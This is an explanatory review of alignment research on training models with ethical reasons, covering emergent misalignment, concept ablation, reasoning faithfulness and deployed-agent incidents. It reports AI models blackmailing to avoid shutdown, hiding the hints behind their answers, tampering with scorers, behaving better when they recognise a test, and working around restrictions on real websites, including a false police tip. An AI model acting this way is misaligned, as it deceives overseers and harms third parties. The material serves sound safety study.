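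### The same code for a different purpose

Changing the user's stated purpose can also affect what a model learns from an action. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a control that Betley and colleagues ran, in which the user in the training examples gave an educational reason for requesting the insecure code. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

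The model seems to have learned something about motives. Writing insecure code for someone who doesn't want it suggests malice or indifference, while writing it for a class on security is helpful. If so, a good reason kept training on insecure code from causing harmful behavior elsewhere. But the reason was in the user's request, so the experiment didn't train the model to state or use it.

*Inoculation Prompting* offers another explanation, which is that training changes a model's general behavior less when the prompt already accounts for the unusual behavior being trained. Developers can use this effect by asking for the unwanted behavior in the training prompt and removing the request afterwards. The models trained on educational requests fit this account, because they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the educational reason.

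A malicious instruction can have the same kind of benefit as the educational request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In standard tests without the instruction, these models showed less broad misalignment than models trained on the code alone. No sensible person would endorse malice as a reason for writing insecure code, so this result seriously weakens Betley and colleagues' control as evidence for human-endorsed reasons. A better test would compare an educational purpose with a malicious one and with a neutral instruction that only asks for insecure code.

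The protection is also incomplete. Telling a model trained on the educational examples "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back a small amount of misalignment, although the ordinary system prompt did not. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, prompts that mentioned insecure code had a similar effect, but caused no misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behavior when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produced. Like the parentheses models that switched rules on unfamiliar strings, these models can behave well on some inputs and keep a different behavior for others.

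### Titles, rules and values

Developers can also vary the reasons in a model specification. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and a specification adapted largely from Claude's constitution. The model wrote its own training problems, solved them and judged the solutions.

The problems came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether the person making a request was authorized. The right response to one was therefore wrong for the other, which made shortcuts less likely to succeed. For each problem, the model wrote up to 16 chains of reasoning and responses while it could see the specification. It then trained on the best of these without the specification, so it had to learn to apply the principles from memory.

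All the training problems were single messages, but the improvement carried over to tests in which the model acted as an email agent about to be replaced. Its average rate of misaligned behavior fell from 79.1% to 3.8% across tests where it had an opportunity for blackmail, leaking information or murder. The model also carried out fewer harmful requests in a separate test of tool use, where its harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 while its performance on harmless tasks stayed the same.

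This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because training also gave the model thousands of new problems and selected its best answers. Another method, Deliberative Alignment, also trains a model on its own reasoning about a specification, and it reduced the rate to 11.6% with simpler problems. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the more elaborate problems. But both methods included reasons, so comparing them can't show what the reasons contributed.

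Zhang and colleagues varied the specification that the model saw while generating training responses. One version explained the values behind each principle, another gave detailed rules instead, and a third kept only the principles' titles. The explanations reduced misalignment more than the titles alone did, but about as much as the detailed rules.

Rules were about as effective as explained values, so the added detail may have been what helped. A title such as "Act within sanctioned limits" leaves out both the reasons and the limits themselves, so a comparison with titles alone would have looked like clear support for explaining values. The similar results for rules count against Askell and Carlsmith's expectation that explained principles generalize better than unexplained constraints, at least for this model and these tests.

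The training examples still contained reasons when the specification used rules, though. With every version, the model had instructions to consider the relevant clauses and work out what they required, so it could supply reasons that the specification lacked. A more direct test would vary the two factors independently, using either rules or values in the specification and either including or omitting the reasoning in the training examples.

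Zhang and colleagues tested how a trained model behaves when it can't reason in writing before it acts. The table shows the rates of misaligned behavior with and without this reasoning. In the reinforcement-learning version, the reward depended only on the final response, not on the reasoning before it.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 38.4% |
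| Reinforcement learning | 9.0% | 32.5% |

Written reasoning clearly helped the trained models. But with thinking off, the fine-tuned model still misbehaved less than half as often as the original, an improvement about 60% as large as the one with thinking on. Training must therefore have changed more than the reasoning the model writes before answering. The fine-tuned model had learned to do the task with thinking on, so some of the increase in misbehavior with thinking off may come from the unfamiliar format.

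The effect differed in the tool-use test. With thinking off, the fine-tuned model's harm score fell further, from 14.8 to 9.5, but its performance on harmless tasks also fell, from 76.7 to 66.4. It seems to have become more cautious in general and less able to tell which requests were harmful.

Training on reasons might teach models a general skill in applying principles, whatever those principles are. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to write a response, criticize it against a list of principles and revise it. The lists changed from one example to the next, so the models could not simply learn one set of values. Given new principles, the trained models wrote responses that judges preferred in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that had only received the principles as instructions. The benefit extended to medicine and finance,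 which the training had not covered. But the models learned from better reasoning and better final responses together, so this experiment doesn't show which one they needed.

### What else could explain the gains

Ethical reasoning often comes with better answers, and a model may benefit from the answers alone. In SIGMA, the quality of the problems made a large difference even though the model's access to reasons did not change. The misalignment rate after reinforcement learning was 9.0% when Zhang and colleagues used problems that the model had checked and improved, and 20.3% when they used the first valid draft of each problem.

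Researchers could separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the explanations' quality by adapting the random-evidence control that Shrestha and colleagues used for questions about pictures. They would keep each refusal the same and add one of three explanations: the right ethical reason, an ethical reason taken from another scenario, or a selfish reason such as the risk of getting caught. Judges would match the three versions for length, clarity and care. If all three reduced misbehavior equally, endorsed reasons would have no special value. None of the experiments described here included this comparison.

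In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behavior than one trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computation. As a control, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This did not significantly improve results on any of the ten tests they chose for comparison, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven.

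This rules out the conversations as the cause but complicates the case for supervising reasons. The reward described what a good response should do, and the researchers did not compare responses that did the same thing for different reasons. Even when all the new conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests from other areas. Training that rewards good behavior can therefore generalize widely without separate supervision of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues' disappointing result with bare refusals may be partly due to a poor choice of examples.

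A model could also improve its scores by refusing more often. In the OpenAI experiment, refusals in the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, and in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. To check whether this explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused. The model trained on beneficial traits still did better in 19 of 20 tests. Experiments on reasons could use the same check, which would show whether training on explanations improves a model's judgment or just makes it more cautious.

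#### More varied training data

Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied training data can improve alignment without any new reasons. They added more complicated system prompts and descriptions of supposedly available tools to training conversations with harmful requests, without changing the requests. The tools were useless for the requests, but the model improved faster on the honeypots. It may have learned that its usual standards also apply when it has tools, a situation that most of its earlier safety training had not covered.

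Variety in the situations is a weak explanation for the difference between the 15% and 3% rates, because both sets of responses used similar scenarios. It could explain more of the advantage of the advice conversations, which covered other kinds of dilemma and were much less like the tests. The appropriate control would compare two versions of every advice conversation, one with the recommendation and its reasons and one with the recommendation alone, so that both sets had equally varied situations.

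SIGMA shows that more examples don't always help. The misalignment rate was 9.8% with one attempt at writing problems from each starting scenario, 1.1% with two, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with eight. Comparisons between training on reasons and training on actions should therefore use the same number of examples and cover the same situations.

#### A different character

Training on ethical reasons may also change the character that a model plays. According to the persona selection model, which Jagadeesh and colleagues use to interpret their results, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If this is right, an example of careful ethical reasoning would both teach the model how to solve one dilemma and give evidence that the assistant is a character who behaves ethically in other situations.

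Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence for this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems improved behavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests. Training on a large collection of stories and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

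The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, so this result fits either account. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have been enough. As a control, researchers could train a model on the same stories without the characters' deliberations. They could also change the assistant's name after training. If the model had learned to respond to the ethical considerations themselves, its behavior should not depend much on its name in the scenario.

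A change of character would strengthen the case for supervising reasons, since it could explain why advice affects actions and why training on health conversations affects honesty in other subjects. But the good behavior might then depend on the model continuing to play that character. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average health score fell by 0.119 for the model trained on beneficial traits and by 0.251 for the model trained on ordinary data. The training on beneficial traits made the good behavior more resistant to the instruction, but the behavior still depended partly on the role.

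#### Recognizing a test

A model may behave well because it has learned to recognize artificial dilemmas. Training on thousands of near-copies of the same dilemmas could make this more likely, especially if every response discusses an obvious ethical temptation. The model might then behave differently in real work, where the same choice looks less like a test.

Claude Sonnet 4's initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have learned about that test from text. It could still have recognized the scenario as artificial. The success of the advice conversations is harder to explain by test recognition because they look much less like the tests, but they could also have taught the model to notice moral dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that awareness of tests may affect measurements of how well alignment generalizes.

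To address this problem, Jagadeesh and colleagues included 16 tests based on conversations from real use. The model trained on beneficial traits did better in 14 of them. Its average gain was 3.6 percentage points across these 16 tests, compared with 9.1 points across all 53. The improvement was therefore not limited to artificial prompts, but recognition of tests could still account for some of the larger gains on the other tests.

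A model trained on reasons may do better only because it recognizes when it is being tested. To check this, researchers would train one model on actions and another on the same actions with reasons, then compare them in both realistic work and obvious tests. They would also need to measure, without relying on the models' own reports, how often each one recognizes a test. If the model trained on reasons did better only when it recognized a test, the reasons would have taught it when to behave well. If it did equally well in cases that neither model recognized as tests, recognition could not explain the benefit.

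## Whether a model acts on the reasons it states

Developers supervise a language model's reasons mostly by training it on written explanations, hoping that whatever produces its actions changes to match, as premise 3 requires. The programming experiment with faulty tests did not determine whether training on a line of reasoning strengthens the hidden computation that originally produced it or only makes the model write such reasoning more often.

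### Written reasoning and hidden computation

Supervised fine-tuning lowers this loss:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is a word in the training text, and p is the probability the model gives it after reading the words before it. The loss falls as the words become more likely, so training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common almost by definition. But the loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model computes them. Suppose a model declines to change some performance data and writes that doing so would falsify records. Training on that sentence might strengthen whatever in the model represents the people who would be misled, or it might strengthen a habit of mentioning falsified records whenever a request involves editing data. If both give the words the same probability, they have the same loss. Premise 1 therefore applies to the computation behind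 a reason as well as to the rules a classifier learns.

As Turner argued, training should favor computations that are already active. But in both the programming experiment and Kutasov and colleagues' training on refusals, the researchers removed the instructions that had prompted the reasoning before training on it, so a computation that responded to those instructions had nothing to respond to during training. GPT-4o also cheated more after training on text from GPT-4o-mini. This can't have strengthened the computation that produced the text, because that computation took place in another model. An increase in written reasoning is therefore only weak evidence about the computation behind it.

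Written reasoning could still improve behavior if the model writes it first and then acts on it. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues truncated Claude models' reasoning, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks.

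Nobody has tested Kutasov and colleagues' results this way. Their training data contained explanations addressed to the user and no private reasoning, yet the model's written reasoning in the blackmail scenario changed. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that using the affair was the most effective way to avoid being shut down. After training on advice, the model listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics and decided to comply with the shutdown. The new reasoning fits the new action, but nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the action depended on it. In SIGMA, part of the improvement remained when the model couldn't reason in writing, but that doesn't show whether its reasons had changed.

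### Hints that models use without mentioning

A more direct test is to give a model a piece of evidence, confirm that it changed the answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) did this by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, using models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

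Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning based only on outcomes made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement soon leveled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, asking each one 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if adding it made the model switch to the hinted answer. The five types of hint that consisted of added text were influential 10,276 times.

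Young scored these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and had three other language models judge it only if the search found none.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and judges |
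|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

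How often models acknowledged the professor hint depends on what counts as acknowledgment. They nearly always mentioned the professor, but by Sonnet's judgment they presented the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer only about half the time. A model can therefore mention evidence and still be misleading about how it used that evidence.

Young's figures are higher than Chen and colleagues', but they don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' earlier test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Comparisons between models within Young's test are more informative. Their rates, as judged by Sonnet, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained very little of the difference.

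People who read only a model's final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone could therefore read its reasoning, find a sensible argument for a correct answer and not know that the answer came from a hint.

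These tests cover multiple-choice questions, where a model can use a hint without writing anything about it. A long task may require a model to write down more of what it is doing. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that incomplete written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring if it tends to reveal safety-relevant behavior. But premise 3 requires a higher standard. If the reasoning omits the evidence behind an answer, people who supervise the text can't object to that evidence and may even reward the omission.

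### What Claude believes and what the model believes

Kutasov and colleagues found a different kind of gap in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. The models answered open-ended questions about values differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", although they were supposed to be Claude. The gap remained when the training also included conversations in which the assistant gave answers that fit the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5, a later released model, had it.

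A model can thus learn which reasons Claude is supposed to have without giving them as its own. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character of Claude. Both answers are stated reasons, so the gap between them doesn't show which, if either, guides the model's actions.

The experiments also provide evidence that the training did more than teach models to recite a document. Models that recalled more facts from the constitution also tended to give better answers about values and to blackmail less. But these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, which could account for part of the pattern.

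### After the bad reasoning disappears

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the problem as making models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust behavior they can't check. He thinks developers have so far met only an easy version of this problem. Models that blackmailed people or pretended to share their developers' goals usually stated their motives in their reasoning, and invented scenarios were enough to expose them.

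Hubinger expects later models to hide bad motives better, partly because models are already getting better at recognizing tests. He also argues that a weak model can't convincingly imitate a superintelligent AI, so training favors playing characters that resemble fictional AIs, which misbehave in obvious ways. A stronger model could base its character on a guess about how a real superintelligence would act. If that character had bad motives, it would be much harder to catch.

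A model that has stopped stating bad reasons may still not be acting on good ones. Suppose developers train a model until it no longer blackmails anyone or writes about doing so. It might refuse because it objects to coercion, because it has learned that stories about affairs and shutdowns call for a refusal, or because it suspects a test, and it could write the same explanation in all three cases.

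Developers can distinguish some of these possibilities by testing the model in situations unlike its training. A model that had only learned to recognize stories about shutdowns should do worse when the temptation takes another form. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on close copies of the blackmail test. The models improved on that test but not on automated audits of other kinds of misbehavior. Training on advice improved results on both, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could also pass the audits.

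Hubinger therefore puts more weight on inspecting models' internals. A more capable model may be better at acting well during a test, but it's less clear that it would be better at doing so without thinking about the test. Inspection can also mislead, since some internal patterns in the parentheses models predicted a rule while working against it. To test inspection methods, Hubinger proposes trying them on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, where they already know what the methods should find. Another proposal is to train models to report their intentions honestly. Hubinger thinks written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal a model's intentions unless a task forces the model to write them down.

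### Removing a concept during training

Instead of supervising what a model writes, developers can try to control which internal features it learns to use. The best-known method for this is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). It relies on the finding that a concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. The activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, h, and a direction is another list of the same length, v, scaled to length 1. The method has four steps:

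1. Find candidate directions, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most.
2. Label the directions that represent a concept the model shouldn't learn to rely on.
3. During fine-tuning, remove the part of the activity that lies along each of these directions, so that h becomes h − (h · v)v. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).
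4. Use the finished model without this subtraction.

While the subtraction is in place, strengthening the concept can't help the model fit the training data, so the model has to learn the task some other way. The training examples don't change.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with other methods on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. After ordinary training, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. CAFT reduced this to 0.5% with principal component analysis and 2.4% with a sparse autoencoder. With CAFT, the model also learned the task less well, writing insecure code in 84.8% or 87.3% of new cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training.

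This is better evidence for premise 3 than any change in written explanations, because people chose a concept inside the model and the same training examples then had a different effect on its behavior. But the result still needs a control that removes random directions, similar to the control Shrestha and colleagues used.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran such a control on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on bad advice. To find the relevant directions in the model's activity, Nadaf had the original version read the same responses twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. Any difference in activity therefore reflected the speaker's supposed character. Removing these directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing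 the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions Nadaf found to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model that makes predictions from medical text. Blocking internal features related to artifacts in the data improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

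However, Nadaf's model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to zero. Removing the directions may have left it unable to play a reckless character at all, rather than just preventing the character from spreading to other subjects. Nadaf used the same alignment rating to measure the bad advice and the wider misbehavior, so the two results aren't independent. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%.

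#### When the concept comes back

A model may also find a way around a blocked feature. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of removing directions. They looked for features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when weakened in a misaligned one. They selected 20, and then added a term to the training loss for each:

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

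Here z is the feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For features whose activity falls as misalignment rises, the difference is reversed. The penalty works much like the explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues, but applies to internal features instead of inputs.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized 20 features that could produce misalignment while training on six kinds of harmful data. This reduced misalignment by 93%, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. With more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. When they searched for such features again, they found others at the same layer that could now produce it. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Training can therefore move an unwanted reason to features that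 nobody is checking, and someone who checked only the original 20 might think it had gone.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports another partial failure. CAFT modestly reduced the biases that training on a narrow subject leaves in a model's internal activity, but substantial bias remained in every model.

#### Blocking the link instead of the concept

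Gilligan-Lee and colleagues have two objections to CAFT. First, it requires someone to know the unwanted concept in advance, but the misalignment caused by insecure code surprised the people who discovered it. Second, it removes the concept itself, which the model may need for legitimate parts of the task. In their view, the problem is the link that training creates between the concept and the task.

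Their alternative, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model as usual and finds the largest single pattern in how each set of weights changed. It then restarts the training and blocks changes along that pattern, leaving whatever the original model had there. On the insecure-code task, the resulting model gave no misaligned answers and still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time.

GRASP doesn't need anyone to label a concept, but it assumes that the unwanted pattern is consistent across examples and more surprising to the original model than the task is, so that the pattern produces the largest change. If the task itself caused the largest change, GRASP would interfere with the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the pattern and judge whether it is worth removing, which brings back some of the human judgment the method was meant to avoid. Nadaf also blocked weight changes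 along the directions linked to reckless speakers, and it made no difference. This doesn't refute GRASP, because the two experiments found their directions in different ways, but it does show that the choice of directions is critical.

### Choosing what preference data teaches

CAFT and related methods mostly address concepts that researchers have deliberately planted or already know about. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find unwanted concepts in ordinary training data before a model learns them. They use Dolci, an open dataset of paired responses with one marked as better.

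The method runs a sparse autoencoder over the responses and groups features that tend to be active together. It then identifies groups that are more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, since training is likely to strengthen these. A language model describes each group, and a person uses the descriptions and examples to decide what to discourage or encourage.

For concepts that appeared throughout the data, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the model's use of each concept changed, compared with 58% for concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt. The method also revealed a presumably unintended problem in Dolci. Some preferred responses complied with unsafe requests, and models trained on the data refused fewer harmful requests than before.

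Once someone has chosen an unwanted concept, there are several ways to stop training from rewarding it. Developers can remove the examples that teach it, or ask for it in the training prompt, as in *Inoculation Prompting*. They can also steer the model toward the concept during training, which leaves less for training to add. CAFT, by contrast, deletes the concept's representation. The most successful method for restoring refusals changed the reward directly:

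r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

Here r is the original reward for response y to prompt x, s measures how strongly the response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 3, while a plain reply has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0. With λ = 0.5, the flattering reply's reward falls to 3.5 and the plain reply's stays at 4, so training now favors the plain one.

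This correction can be applied to refusals, with its sign reversed to encourage them. It was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and it worked on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Concepts that occur together were harder to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, most methods also changed others, such as emojis and tables. Sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but reduced the targeted habit less. The researchers also targeted four unwanted behaviors that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in answers about physics. Only one, adding invented links to answers on sensitive subjects, fell by a statistically significant amount. Flattery in general barely changed, even when the correction was strong enough to make the model less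 accurate.

These experiments show that people can influence what training rewards in a response, but they provide less evidence than CAFT does about the reasons a model acts on. Bold text and refusals are features of the output, and a model could refuse more often for a good or bad reason.

The methods also differ in who decides what is unwanted. In CAFT, whoever labels the directions decides. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose features based on a language model's judgments of which answers were misaligned. In Bhalla and colleagues' method, people decide, but they rely on a language model's descriptions, and those descriptions could be wrong in the same way as the two readings of the "doctor" neuron.

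Nearly everyone would reject malice as a reason for giving advice, but people disagree more about other concepts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also trained a small model on financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 without GRASP and to 0.397 with it. They used the original model's 0.336 as the baseline, but people with different politics might not agree that that model was neutral.

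## How deployed models trained on reasons have behaved

Anthropic now trains its released models on principles and explanations, so their behavior tests the argument outside the training experiments. The main advantage of this test is that nobody designs the opportunities to misbehave, whereas in the blackmail scenario researchers decided in advance what the model could do wrong. When an agent misbehaves on a real website that no tester prepared, an unrealistic scenario can't be the cause.

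Observing deployed models is much worse at revealing why they behave as they do than how they behave. Anthropic didn't release a version of each model trained on the same data without the explanations, so there is no control to compare with the released model. Between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the company also changed its reinforcement-learning tasks, rewards and other training data, any of which could have changed the model's behavior.

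Counts of failures are hard to interpret too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts. A language model labeled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions had no problems, so the reports suggest that agents fail in ordinary work but don't show how often.

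### Two ways to pass the blackmail test

In Anthropic's tests, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail, but Anthropic achieved this in two ways. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test. From Opus 4.5 onward, it instead used documents about Claude's constitution, carefully reasoned answers to difficult questions and more varied reinforcement learning.

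Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero and Opus 4.5's was zero, so the test barely distinguished them. In situations far from its training, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. The parentheses models also had similar scores on familiar cases but differed elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies of a test risky because it removes the bad behavior mainly from the test that would have revealed it.

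This is the best evidence from released models that the right reasons make good behavior more likely, which is the weak form of the conclusion. But the models differ in many ways. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, for example, although size is unlikely to be the whole explanation because one of the two 4.6 models is a Sonnet. The other changes to training are harder to rule out as explanations.

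A score of zero also applies only to the situations tested. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful actions that their tests don't detect. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents. In the cases it describes, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript, and coached a person acting on their behalf.

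### Unplanned actions on real websites

In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the review revealed some failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes the less serious cases. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and exceeded the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

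Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents occurred, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected. The report shows that these failures happen in conditions nobody designed, but without those figures it can't show whether training on reasons has made them rarer.

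The most widely reported case involved Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model reached a page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The tip was marked as spam, and police did not pass it on for investigation.

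Haiku 4.5 had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic notes that these did not rule out submitting forms. Askell and Carlsmith hoped explanations would fill this kind of gap, since a model that understood why such actions were forbidden on other people's websites should also have objected to sending the police a false tip. Haiku 4.5 came out before Anthropic adopted the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe, so the false tip is not a failure of those methods. It may be an example of the problem they were meant to solve.

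### What a ranking of cheating rates compares

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures comparing how often different companies' agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the rate over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

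The table shows some of the results. The figures for the Claude models and Grok appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
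| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Anthropic has published long explanations of the values it wants Claude to have, and its models cheat much less than Grok, but this doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference. OpenAI's models cheat even less, and they can't serve as a control group because OpenAI developed Deliberative Alignment, which also trains models on reasons. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so models from the same company can differ far more than the best models from different companies.

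How often a model cheats is also a poor measure of this kind of training. Models learn to cheat largely from reinforcement-learning tasks that mistakenly reward it, so a company that fixes more of those tasks should get a more honest agent without teaching it any new reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages it.

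The ranking also depends on which scenarios are chosen. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's tests. On another benchmark, which *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes as still in progress, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

In the same post, peralice suggests that tests may understate how often the newest models cheat. In one environment that tempts agents to take a shortcut, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 avoided shortcuts because they defeat the purpose of the task, the added line should have made little difference. A more innocent explanation is that the model took the line to mean that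 its conduct mattered as well as its score. The result comes from a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

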